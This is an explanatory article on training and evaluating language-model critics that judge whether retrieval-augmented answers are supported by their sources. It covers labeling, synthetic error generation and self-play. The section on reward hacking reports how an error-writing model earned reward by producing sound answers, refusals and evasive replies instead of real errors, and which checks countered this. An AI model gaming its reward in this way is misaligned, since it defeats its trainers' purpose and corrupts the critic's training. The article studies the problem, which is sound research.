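# Training language-model critics to check whether an answer is supported by retrieved evidence

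## What the critic is asked to judge, and how it is trained and scored

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model, called the generator, receives a question together with documents retrieved to help answer it, from sources such as the web, a company's files or a medical database. The documents supply facts that the model's training data lacked, and readers can check the answer against them. The generator can still contradict a document, add a detail that no document contains, or reach a conclusion that the documents do not support. A critic is a second model trained to catch these failures by comparing the generator's answer, or its reasoning, with the retrieved documents.

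A search component first retrieves a handful of passages for the question. The generator reads the question and the passages and writes an answer, in some systems with step-by-step reasoning. Another component may then split the answer into atomic claims, statements small enough to be judged supported or unsupported as a whole. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) treats this sequence as a standard front end to which different checkers can attach. The critic comes last, and its output may go to a human reviewer, cause the system to withhold the answer, or return to the generator as a request for revision. A generator can also judge its own answer without a separately trained critic, which is called a self-check. Self-RAG, whose generator emits special markers grading its own text, is a well-known related method.

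Every critic returns at least a verdict, and some return more. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained one version of their checker to also mark the exact span of text that the source does not support. Human annotators later marked such spans for RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers. In *ALIGNRAG*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a critic that writes a critique in prose. The system adds the critique to the generator's prompt, the generator rewrites its reasoning, and the cycle can repeat. In *CRITIC-R1*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine these kinds of output. Their critic gives a verdict (CORRECT, INCORRECT or UNSURE), a location (the reasoning, a numbered document or the final answer), a reason, and a fix, such as a search for additional evidence.

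### The test for support

Most definitions of support go back to a test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021). A statement s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to P, s". The statement must first make sense on its own, so "he was 25 years old" can't be tested until someone fills in who and when. The source may support a statement by inference. In one of the paper's examples, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, in November 1968. It supports the claim that Harrison was 25 at the release, although the number 25 doesn't appear in it.

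The test has no sharp boundary, because judging support can require background knowledge that varies from person to person. Rashkin and colleagues also consider a source that gives the running times of three films and a claim about the total length of "The Lord of the Rings" trilogy. The addition is easy, but the reader has to know already that these three films make up the trilogy.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, use nearly the same wording to train a critic. They call a claim hallucinated if it contradicts the document, misinterprets it, or cannot be verified from it. Researchers use "faithful", "grounded" and "attributable" for roughly what "supported" means here.

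An invented case shows how the labels fall. Someone asks for a few facts about the Forth Bridge in Scotland, and the search returns two passages:

> Passage A. The Forth Bridge, a railway bridge west of Edinburgh, opened in March 1890.
>
> Passage B. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed the Forth Bridge, which crosses the Firth of Forth.

The generator's answer makes three claims.

| Claim in the answer | Evidence in the passages | Label | True? |
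|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1890. | The date is in Passage A. | Supported | Yes |
| Thomas Bouch designed it. | Passage B has two other designers. | Unsupported (contradicted) | No |
| It became a World Heritage Site in 2015. | None. | Unsupported (unverifiable) | Yes |

A critic that checks for support should flag both the Bouch claim and the heritage claim. The heritage claim is true, but a reader who has only the two passages cannot tell whether it is true or made up.

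A score that counts only contradictions can be high even when an answer has no evidence to support it. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used such a faithfulness metric. Systems scored between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieved passages, but 0.978 without any, because there was nothing to contradict. The paper calls this increase a measurement artifact.

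Unverifiable claims were mostly false in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), where annotators marked one-sentence summaries of 500 news articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained material that the article did not support. Most of this material was extrinsic, meaning that it was absent from the article, and over 90% of the extrinsic additions were erroneous. That 90% is a poor guide to today's generators, because the summarizers were weak by current standards and the pretrained ones already had the largest share of true additions. The paper's other category, intrinsic, covers material from the article that the summary misrepresents. It is close to "contradicted" but broader, since it includes a summary that called a politician a *former* mayoral candidate, which the article neither confirmed nor plainly denied.

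Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may add background knowledge its source does not support, as long as the result is factual. That is reasonable for news summaries, but harder to defend when the point of retrieval is to let someone check the answer. The critics in this literature mostly treat any unsupported addition as a fault.

Two retrieved passages can also disagree with each other. Jenkins and Cardei give the example of the claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed on 10 February 2020. One revision of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627, so one passage supports the claim and the other refutes it. A yes-or-no label would not show this conflict, so their method returns a set of supporting passages and a separate set of refuting ones.

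### Supported and correct

In question-answering research, an answer is correct if it matches the reference answer stored with the question. Whether it is supported depends on how it relates to the retrieved passages, so an answer can be correct but unsupported, or supported but incorrect. Suppose the question is when the Forth Bridge became a World Heritage Site, and the reference answer is 2015.

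| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | A passage contains the date 2015, and the answer is 2015. | A faulty passage contains the date 2014, and the answer repeats it. |
| **Unsupported** | No passage contains a date; the generator produces 2015 from its training. | No passage contains a date; the generator produces 2008. |

A longer answer can fall into more than one cell. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering over company data, notes that a response may contain both the expected values and unsupported claims. A response that admits the evidence is missing can be faithful but still count as incorrect if the question was answerable. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) calls the goals of faithfulness and correctness "related but not identical" and notes that a reward for the final answer does not by itself separate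 them.

*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a report on an entry to a scientific question-answering contest, shows that a system can score well even when its citations support its answers weakly. GPT-5.5 generally led the official leaderboard scores, but its citation faithfulness, an automatic measure of how well the cited passages support the answer, was only 0.417. A pipeline with corrective steps for retrieval and citation reached 0.758 and abstained when the passages lacked the answer, but it scored lower on the leaderboard. This comparison is between whole systems and does not show that the corrective steps work, since they brought no statistically significant gain in citation faithfulness. Even a high citation faithfulness score does not show whether the system drew its answer from the cited passage or the passage merely agrees with it.

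Some critics learn from labels of support and others from labels of correctness. Si and colleagues train theirs on pairs of documents and claims, labeled 1 if the claim is faithful to the document and 0 if not. Xiao and colleagues use a stronger language model as a teacher, which reads the question, the generator's whole trajectory, the retrieved context and the reference answer. The teacher writes several critiques, and their most common verdict becomes the label. This label mainly measures correctness, because the verdict is on whether the answer is right, although the teacher also sees the evidence. Wei and colleagues score their critic more indirectly, by whether the generator's final answers match the references after revision.

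If a model correctly answers "2015" but no retrieved passage contains that answer, a critic trained on support should flag it, while a critic trained on correctness should accept it. Flagging it raises recall under support labels but raises the false-alarm rate under correctness labels. Published figures for the two kinds of critic are therefore not comparable, even when the metrics have the same names.

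### Three training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce target outputs. For a critic, the input is the passages and the answer, and the target is the verdict or critique it should write. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the target. If the critic gives the right verdict a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39; at 0.9 it falls to 0.11. Wei and colleagues train their critic this way on written critiques. SFT's weakness is that it teaches the model to imitate. Si and colleagues argue that a critic trained only with SFT easily memorizes simple samples, struggles with complex ones, and often writes explanations that are right but unclear.

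Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, learns from pairs. For one input there is a preferred output (say, a critique pointing out that Passage B has Fowler and Baker as the designers) and a rejected one (a critique that passes the Bouch claim). The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

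where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, σ the logistic function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the copy. At the start both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred critique and halves that of the rejected one, the loss with β = 0.1 drops to 0.626. Each update raises the preferred output and lowers the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

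Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, so it needs a rule that scores outputs but no model output to copy. The critic samples several outputs for the same input, the rule gives each a reward, and each output's advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. For example, the critic might sample four verdicts on the Bouch claim, three "unsupported" and one "supported", where a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Si and colleagues use this reward for the verdict and add separate rewards for format and explanation.

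The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct verdict gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and the incorrect verdict gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73.

If all four verdicts had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the critic would have learned nothing about the verdict from that group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which applies a variant of GRPO to mathematics, filters out such groups. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when nearly all outputs in a group are right or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation is then small. A single right verdict among sixteen gets an advantage of +3.87, whereas each right verdict in an even split gets +1. Very hard and very easy claims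 can therefore affect the critic's training more than their number would suggest.

These methods are often used in sequence. Si et al. and Xiao et al. both start with SFT, which teaches the output format among other things, and then use GRPO.

### Scoring a critic

Papers often score critics with four measures. Recall is the share of real errors that the critic flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound claims that it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Some papers also report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of sound claims that the critic does not flag.

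The Forth Bridge answer has two unsupported claims and one supported claim. A cautious critic flags only the Bouch claim, while an indiscriminate one flags all three.

| | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only the Bouch claim | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Flags all three claims | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The critic that flags every claim has the better F1. F1 doesn't count the sound claims a critic correctly passes, so when errors are common, a critic that flags everything can score higher than one that tells sound claims from unsound ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as that of a critic that flags nothing.

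Precision depends on what share of the claims are unsupported. If a critic with a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10% reads 1,000 claims, half of them unsupported, it raises 250 true flags and 50 false ones, for a precision of 83%. If only 5% are unsupported, the same critic raises 25 true flags and 95 false ones, and its precision falls to 21%. Precision measured on a test set with many errors can therefore overstate the share of flags that will be correct in use, where errors may be rarer.

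The unit of scoring also affects a critic's score. If the whole answer counts as one item, a critic that wrongly flags the opening date and misses both real errors still gets full credit for this answer, because the answer does contain an error.

### From entailment classifiers to critics

The task comes from textual entailment, also called natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one short text follows from another. Kryściński and colleagues tested such a classifier on 503 hand-labelled pairs of sentences and source documents from news summarization, and its balanced accuracy was 51.5%, barely above chance. The same base model reached 74.2% when they trained it instead on artificial errors, made by swapping names and numbers or inserting negations in sentences from news articles. One likely reason for the gap is that entailment datasets pair single sentences, while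 checking a summary can require the whole document.

Large language models then made it possible to skip the training and prompt a model to act as judge. *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes how the contest's organizers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract the claims from each answer and check whether at least one retrieved passage entailed each claim. They scored correctness separately, in part by how much of the reference answer's vital information the response covered. Prompting a model this large to judge every answer is expensive, and Si and colleagues give this as the reason for turning to small specialized checkers. Their example is MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model that matched GPT-4o after training on synthetic data. Some later critics also explain, locate or repair the error. The older classifiers are still used as components. Jenkins and Cardei use one to score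 every pair of claim and passage, and report that the final verdict is more accurate when the classifier is better.

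## Where examples of unsupported answers come from

Every method of training a critic needs answers with known faults. In SFT, the fault shapes the target text, and in GRPO it determines which of the critic's verdicts earn a reward. These answers are expensive to collect because annotators must read the passages closely enough to notice when a claim is missing from them. A good generator adds to the expense, since annotators may read many sound answers before finding a faulty one. Researchers have therefore gradually handed the work to language models, first to label answers and then to write the errors.

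### Errors that people marked

Researchers still train and test critics on *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which dates from a time when people did the labeling. It covers three tasks given to six language models released in 2023. For question answering, the models answered 989 everyday questions from a collection of web searches, using three retrieved passages for each. For data-to-text writing, they wrote short descriptions from 1,033 Yelp business records, each with a few customer reviews. For summarization, they summarized 943 news articles. Each model answered every item once, for a total of 17,790 answers.

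The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field and earned $25 an hour. Each saw the source material and all six answers on one page. They marked the exact span of every error and classified it as either a conflict with the source or information with no basis in it, and as either evident or subtle. One question was how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to a retrieved passage, the recommended time for a 3D scan is 20 to 32 weeks, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model answered that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks, and this error is labeled an evident conflict in the corpus.

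Two people labeled each answer independently. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained an error but only 78.8% of the time on which spans were wrong, and large differences went to a third review. The task is hard even for trained annotators. For the benchmark in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators sorted sentences into four classes. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

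Niu and colleagues also had to decide how to label cases on which reasonable people differ. They count a statement as an error if the source lacks it, even when it may be true (that a restaurant takes credit cards, for instance), but they flag these spans so that other researchers can exclude them. If a field in a Yelp record is empty and the answer treats it as a "no", they count that as baseless information and mark it with a separate flag. A critic trained on the corpus learns these conventions.

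The annotators found errors in 43.1% of the answers. The rate was 68.6% for the business descriptions and about 30% for each of the other two tasks, and it varied even more between models.

| Model | Question-answering replies with an error | All replies with an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 8% | 14% |
| Llama-2-70B | 32% | 47% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40% | 57% |
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 62% |
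| Mistral-7B | 38% | 66% |

The two OpenAI models wrote a third of the answers but only about a tenth of the faulty ones. A critic trained on RAGTruth therefore learns mostly from the mistakes of small open models from 2023. Collecting faulty answers this way also gets harder as generators improve. At GPT-4's error rate in question answering, shown in the table, an annotator reads about twenty answers to find one with an error.

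### Labels from a larger model

Researchers can extend such a corpus to newer generators without hiring annotators by having a larger model mark the spans. *LEMON* (2026) does this for three newer models, using Qwen2.5-32B as the labeler and RAGTruth's original instructions as the prompt. In a checked sample, most flagged spans were real errors and clear misses were rare. The main fault was over-flagging, especially in question answering and the business descriptions, so a critic trained on these labels will also learn some of the false alarms.

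In *MedRAGChecker*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to label claims from medical answers as entailed, neutral or contradicted, and then trained three small models to reproduce the labels. Together, the small models matched GPT-4.1 on 87.4% of claims, but their F1 was only 41.3 on contradicted claims, compared with 95.0 on neutral ones. Contradicted claims are rarer and the most likely to harm a patient. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4.1, so a small model got credit whenever it copied one of GPT-4.1's mistakes.

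### Errors written to order

If someone builds a faulty example on purpose, nobody has to label it afterward. Kryściński and colleagues did this in 2019 by using simple rules to swap names or insert negations. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, objected that such rules copy the mistakes of older summarization systems and may not carry over to the errors of newer models. They used GPT-4 to write examples in which a critic has to check several facts, each against more than one sentence.

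Their first procedure starts from a claim and writes a document to go with it.

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish the fact only when combined. For "the Forth Bridge opened in 1890", an invented pair might be "Work on the bridge began in 1882" and "The bridge opened eight years after work began".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all of these sentences in its own words, without drawing the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
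4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence left out. Without the 1882 sentence, the reader can no longer work out the opening date, so the new document should fail to support the claim.
5. The program combines the atomic facts into every possible smaller claim and labels each one against each document.

A claim with three facts yields 2³ − 1 = 7 claims, one for each non-empty subset of the facts. A document missing the evidence for one fact supports the three claims that omit that fact but not the four that include it. The same claim and the same document therefore each appear with both labels, so a critic can't do well by looking at only the claim or only the document.

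Step 4 often fails. By GPT-4's own check, 53% of the documents meant to lack support for the claim still supported it. Tang and colleagues note that the remaining sentences can be redundant, and they discarded the documents that failed the check.

The second procedure starts from real news articles, so that the documents are more like those a critic will process in use. A program cuts each article into three chunks, and GPT-4 writes a one-sentence summary of each. Tang and colleagues assume these summaries are supported because the chunks are short. The program then deletes the sentences of a chunk one at a time, and after each deletion GPT-4 decides which facts in the summary still follow. GPT-4 also checks each summary against the other two chunks, which may support parts of it indirectly. Together, the two procedures produced about 14,000 examples from roughly 400 Wikipedia claims and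 300 articles.

Three of the researchers then labeled 40 examples from each procedure by hand, without seeing the automatic labels, and settled their differences by discussion. The automatic labels were right for 80% of the first set and 78% of the second. Single annotators were right for 85% and 88%, though with only 40 examples per set, each of these figures could be off by about ten points. Some of the disputes had no clear answer. In one example, the claim was that a couple married in the village of Spean Bridge, but the document only described them living there after the wedding. Each example took a person about 100 seconds to label, which would cost roughly 70 cents at RAGTruth's rate of pay, compared with the two cents Ji and colleagues paid for a GPT-4.1 verdict.

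Training on the synthetic examples still helped, even though a fifth of their labels were wrong. Tang and colleagues tested on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they assembled from ten human-labeled datasets. Their best model reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% with the synthetic examples, compared with 59.9% with only a set of ordinary entailment examples. Much of this gap depends on the threshold score above which the critic labels an answer "supported". When the researchers tuned that threshold separately for each dataset, the figures were 75.1% and 69.1%, so the synthetic examples seem to have improved both the critic's ability to distinguish supported from unsupported answers and the placement of its threshold.

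The long procedure also worked better than a simpler one, in which Tang and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly for a supporting and a non-supporting document, or for a summary with an error inserted. Critics trained on these simpler examples did poorly on held-out examples from the long procedures, and one did worse than chance. This shows that the simpler procedure does little to teach a critic to combine sentences. Because all the test examples were synthetic, it doesn't show how many real errors such a critic would miss.

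### Claims that join several facts

MiniCheck's claims were still simpler than what generators write. *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this by counting hops, which are links between two entities. The claim that Fowler designed a railway bridge that opened in March 1890 takes two hops, from Fowler to the Forth Bridge and from the bridge to its opening date. Among supported claims, 71% of those from MiniCheck's second procedure needed a single hop, compared with 51% of the question-answering claims in RAGTruth and 43% of those in its other two tasks. Claims with three or more hops made up 6% of the MiniCheck set and 25% of those in RAGTruth's business descriptions.

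Lei and colleagues close the gap by building claims from a graph. GPT-4o reads a document and lists pairs of entities, with a short sentence on how each pair is related. A program picks a chain of three or four relations from this graph, and GPT-4o writes a claim that mentions every entity in the chain. The document and the claim form a supported example. To make an unsupported example, GPT-4o removes one randomly chosen relation in the chain from the document and leaves the claim unchanged.

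A claim is labelled supported if the document contains the full chain and unsupported if a link has been deleted, so no model has to decide the label. Lei and colleagues think this is why their critic could outperform GPT-4o, the model that wrote its training data. However, no step checks whether the deletion worked. The document may still imply the deleted relation elsewhere, in which case the example has the wrong label. The 53% failure rate in MiniCheck's step 4 suggests that this risk is real, though it is not an estimate for FactCG, which uses a different deletion method.

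The graph procedure produced 2,068 examples. Another 14,646 came from two existing collections of multi-hop questions, after a model rewrote their question-answer pairs as statements. For one of these collections, HotpotQA, Lei and colleagues kept only the examples that an ordinary entailment classifier got wrong. This selects for difficult examples, but probably also for mislabeled ones, because a correct prediction on a mislabeled example is counted as an error.

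Removing all of the new examples lowered balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact by 1.3 to 3.1 points, depending on the base model, and each experiment ran only once. Lei and colleagues tested the examples' effect more directly by taking claims that need at least two sentences of evidence and deleting one of the needed sentences. A critic that combines the sentences should accept the claim with the full document and reject it with the shortened one. After the deletion, the FactCG critics rejected only 45% to 54% of the claims they had accepted with the full document, though the corresponding MiniCheck critics rejected fewer, at 34% to 38%.

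*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds multi-hop examples differently. A model takes a fact from a Wikipedia article ("Computers can execute programs"), asks a question about it ("What is a computer program?"), and answers the question from a second article. After a few of these steps, it writes a statement that depends on all of the articles. To make the statement unsupported, the researchers drop some of the articles or change a detail. They added 25,200 of these examples to 57,000 ordinary entailment examples and measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. It rose from 75.6 to 81.0 on a multi-hop test called Hover, and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench, which includes tables and other complex formats. Scores on simpler tests rose by a point or less, so the amount of extra data alone is unlikely to explain the larger gains.

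All of these examples contain deliberate errors generated by a model. Niu and colleagues warned that artificial errors can differ substantially from natural ones, and *HalluPeer* (2026), a study of scientific peer reviews, gives a rough idea of how much that matters. Its detectors were trained only on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted into reviews. Their scores barely changed when other models inserted the test errors, so they had not just learned Qwen3-32B's error patterns. The researchers then searched 1,161 authentic reviews by hand and found 20 genuine errors. The best detector caught all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. If each remaining review counts as one sound item, that is about 250 false flags, and only about 7% of the detector's flags would be right. In this small sample, training on synthetic errors was enough for the detector to find the genuine ones, but it also produced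 far too many false alarms.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Researchers judge synthetic labels against human labels, but human labels also contain mistakes. Seo and colleagues assembled 1,749 document-statement pairs from 14 human-labeled benchmarks, including RAGTruth. They first removed statements that no one could check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where nothing shows what "this" refers to. That filter alone removed about 42% of the original examples.

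To find bad labels without rereading every pair, the researchers had four language models judge each pair and explain their verdicts. In 40% of the pairs, at least one model's verdict differed from the human label. The researchers used three more prompts to grade the explanations on whether they covered every part of the statement, whether the verdict followed from the reasoning, and whether each step was sound. Only 344 pairs had an explanation that
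 disagreed with the human label and passed all three checks. Two of the researchers read each of these pairs, taking about four minutes per pair, and at first agreed on only 52.4% of them. After a second round, they sorted the pairs as follows.

| Finding | Pairs | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The human label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The label was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

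They corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous pairs to a separate set. The most common source of ambiguity, at 38%, was incomplete or indirect information in the document. Another 30% came from wording with more than one meaning, and 20% from background knowledge that only some readers have. In one example, a reader has to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. The remaining cases mostly involved rounding.

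The cleaning showed that a few hundred doubtful examples can change which critic looks best. A later version of MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, fell from second to fifth place among nine models, behind three larger ones it had seemed to beat. On the ambiguous pairs alone, it scored highest, with a macro F1 of 30.9 against 9.4 for OpenAI's o1. Scores on these pairs are very low partly because a pair could enter the ambiguous set only if some language model had disputed its label.

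Seo and colleagues warn against extending the figure of 16% for wrong or ambiguous labels from this sample to the full benchmarks, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the data. The method also misses errors where all four models made the same mistake as the human annotator, since nobody looked at those pairs again.

Most of the corrections seem to have changed "unsupported" to "supported". Among summaries of CNN articles, the number of supported examples rose from 47 to 62 and the number of unsupported ones fell from 47 to 21. Before the cleaning, a critic lost points for correctly accepting one of the mislabelled summaries. For RAGTruth, by contrast, another review found many errors that the original annotators had missed. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original labels with a refined set. The two differ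 in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of these the original annotators had marked no error. In one, according to the source, an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer gives "100 passengers and 5 crew".

That is a clear mistake that the annotators missed. But 56% of the 3,540 new spans in the refined set fall under "unsupported generalization" or "inference stated as fact", where the verdict depends on how much inference a reader will allow. Seo and colleagues, who first filtered out vague statements, saw no such shift in their 100 examples from RAGTruth. They set seven aside as ambiguous, and the number of supported examples stayed at 50. So the new spans may come more from a stricter labeling standard than from errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed.

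### Self-play between a critic and an error writer

MiniCheck and FactCG create all their examples before training starts. Once a critic has learned to catch the kinds of errors in those examples, more of them teach it little. In GRPO, when every sampled verdict on an example is right, every advantage is zero, so the critic learns nothing from that example. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that produces the errors together with the critic, so that the errors get harder as the critic improves.

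One copy of a base model becomes the critic (the paper's "detector"). It lists the unsupported spans in an answer, and an empty list counts as a verdict of "supported". A second copy of the same model (the paper's "generator") receives a question, its passages, and an instruction to write a plausible but incorrect answer that contradicts the passages or goes beyond them. The instruction doesn't prescribe a strategy, so that new kinds of error can emerge during training.

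Yang and colleagues first train the critic with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on RAGTruth. One version reasons before giving its verdict, but RAGTruth has no written reasoning for it to imitate. So they have the base model make several attempts at checking each answer, and keep those whose flagged spans cover every error the human annotators marked. This filter would accept an attempt that also flags supported text, but the resulting critic flagged too little, with a precision of 79.6% and a recall of 59.1%.

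Each round of self-play then has two halves, both with GRPO and with questions from HotpotQA. In the first half the critic stays frozen while the error writer trains. The critic judges each answer ten times, at a sampling temperature high enough for its verdicts to vary. If p is the share of the ten verdicts that catch the error, the error writer's reward is

reward = 1 − p if p > 0, and 0 if p = 0

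| Times the critic catches the error, out of ten | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the error writer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

The reward is highest for errors that the critic catches rarely. It is zero for errors that the critic always catches, because they are too easy, and for errors that it never catches, because GRPO provides no training signal when the verdicts are all wrong, just as when they are all right.

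In the second half of each round, the error writer stays frozen and produces answers for the critic to train on. Yang and colleagues keep the answers that earn a positive reward. To get supported answers, they prompt the base model to answer strictly from the passages, then filter the results against HotpotQA's reference answers. The critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. It gets no reward for locating the error, because an error writer this small can't reliably mark its own errors. The next round starts with the improved critic.

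### Reward hacking and the checks against it

The reward has a serious flaw because the procedure labels everything the error writer produces as unsupported, whether or not it contains an error. Suppose the error writer ignores its instruction and gives a sound answer. A decent critic accepts such answers nearly every time, but it may wrongly reject this one once in ten noisy verdicts. Then p is 0.1 and the reward is 0.9, the highest possible with ten verdicts. A real error that the critic catches half the time gets only 0.5. Sound answers are also easier to write than subtle errors, so training pushes the error writer toward them.

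This is reward hacking, and it also damages the critic. In the second half of the round, the critic trains on sound answers labeled "unsupported" and earns a reward for flagging them. It learns to raise false alarms, which let the error writer keep earning rewards for sound answers.

Yang and colleagues add two checks, and a reply must pass at least one of them to receive any reward. The first looks in the reply for the reference answer that comes with each HotpotQA question, using a text search for the exact words and the base model for aliases and variants. If the reference answer is missing, the reply counts as contradicting the passages. The second check runs a standard program for recognizing names, dates and numbers over the question, the passages and the reply. Any name, date or number in the reply that appears in neither the question nor the passages counts as an unsupported addition.

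The error writer then began producing refusals and empty phrases, which pass the first check because they don't contain the reference answer, but which make no false statement. For example, one question in the paper's prompts asks what year an English chemist died. Replying that William Crookes was a prominent chemist active in the mid-19th century avoids the question, while replying that he died in 1905 is an error. Yang and colleagues look for refusals by keyword and for evasive replies by prompting the base model, and they give both a reward of −1.

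Both checks only approximate the test for support. A sound inference can introduce a new number, as with George Harrison's age of 25, and the second check would count it as an error. A reply can also get the main answer right and use only names from the passages, but misstate how two of them are related. Such a reply gets no reward, so training doesn't encourage the error writer to produce it. The resulting examples probably include more wrong final answers and invented details than misreadings of the kind RAGTruth's annotators called subtle conflicts.

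To see what the checks contribute, Yang and colleagues trained error writers without them and had each version answer 500 held-out questions.

| Version | Genuine errors in a hand-checked sample | Average reward | Answers kept for training the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks | 90% | 0.288 | 91 of 500 |
| Without the penalty for trivial replies | 70% | 0.333 | 277 of 500 |
| Without the two error checks | 0% | 1.000 | 500 of 500 |
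| Without any of them | 0% | 1.000 | 500 of 500 |

Without the two error checks, the average reward is a perfect 1.000, but the data are useless. The percentages in the first column come from only ten hand-checked examples per version. Nine errors out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 55%, and none out of ten with a rate as high as about 31%. The difference between 90% and 0% is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 90% and 70% could be, so the sample is too small to show how useful the penalty for trivial replies is. The average reward of 1.000 is also odd, because the published formula gives at most 0.9 with ten verdicts. These runs may have used a different rule for answers that the critic never flags.

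### What the rounds of self-play added

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the version of the critic that reasons first. They scored this critic on RAGTruth's test answers, counting each answer as one item and averaging over the three tasks.

| Stage | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on its own filtered reasoning | 59.1 | 79.6 | 67.4 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on RAGTruth's labels | 63.1 | 79.6 | 70.1 |
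| Self-play, round 1 | 69.9 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| Self-play, round 2 | 70.8 | 77.5 | 73.8 |
| Self-play, round 3 | 72.4 | 77.2 | 74.3 |

Nearly all of the gain is in recall, while precision fell by about two points. The first round brought the largest improvement, and the later gains of 0.9 and 0.5 points are small enough to need confirmation from repeated runs. All of the self-play examples are question answering, yet between the second row and the last, F1 rose by 1.4 points on question answering and by 9.2 on the business descriptions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to reasoning that carries over from one task to another. The business descriptions also had more room for improvement, because recall on them had been only 61%.

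The paper describes its method as working without external supervision. This is true of the written reasoning, but the critic starts from RAGTruth's human labels, and the checks depend on HotpotQA's reference answers. Human labels were also a stronger training signal than self-play. A critic trained from the same base model through SFT directly on RAGTruth's spans, without the reasoning, scored 78.9, more than four points above the third round of self-play. Adding one round of self-play raised that score to 80.5. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base, the added round raised the score from 77.3 to 78.4.

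These gains might have come from more training alone, rather than from changes to the error writer. To test this, Yang and colleagues froze the error writer in its original state for both rounds and gave the critic the same amount of reinforcement learning. They used a smaller base model, Qwen3-4B, and Seo and colleagues' cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact. The scores are macro F1.

| | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 |
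|---|---|---|---|
| Error writer keeps training | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Error writer stays frozen | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

In the first round, the frozen error writer was almost as useful as the one that was still being trained. In the second, it made the critic worse, leaving it nearly nine points below its starting score. The critic's score fell from the first round to the second on all eleven datasets (the benchmark now includes RAGTruth), and by more than ten points on six of them. The largest drop, from 84.4 to 62.6, was on summaries of city council meetings, and the smallest, from 89.0 to 87.9, was on a set of short, self-contained facts.

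The result supports the claim that a fixed source of errors becomes less useful when it is reused, at least for this one base model. It is weaker evidence that the errors must come from an opponent trained against the critic. The frozen error writer supplied the same kind of example in both rounds, and using a different fixed model or a procedure like FactCG's for the second round might also have avoided the collapse.

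## Learning to write critiques from pairs of answers and error categories

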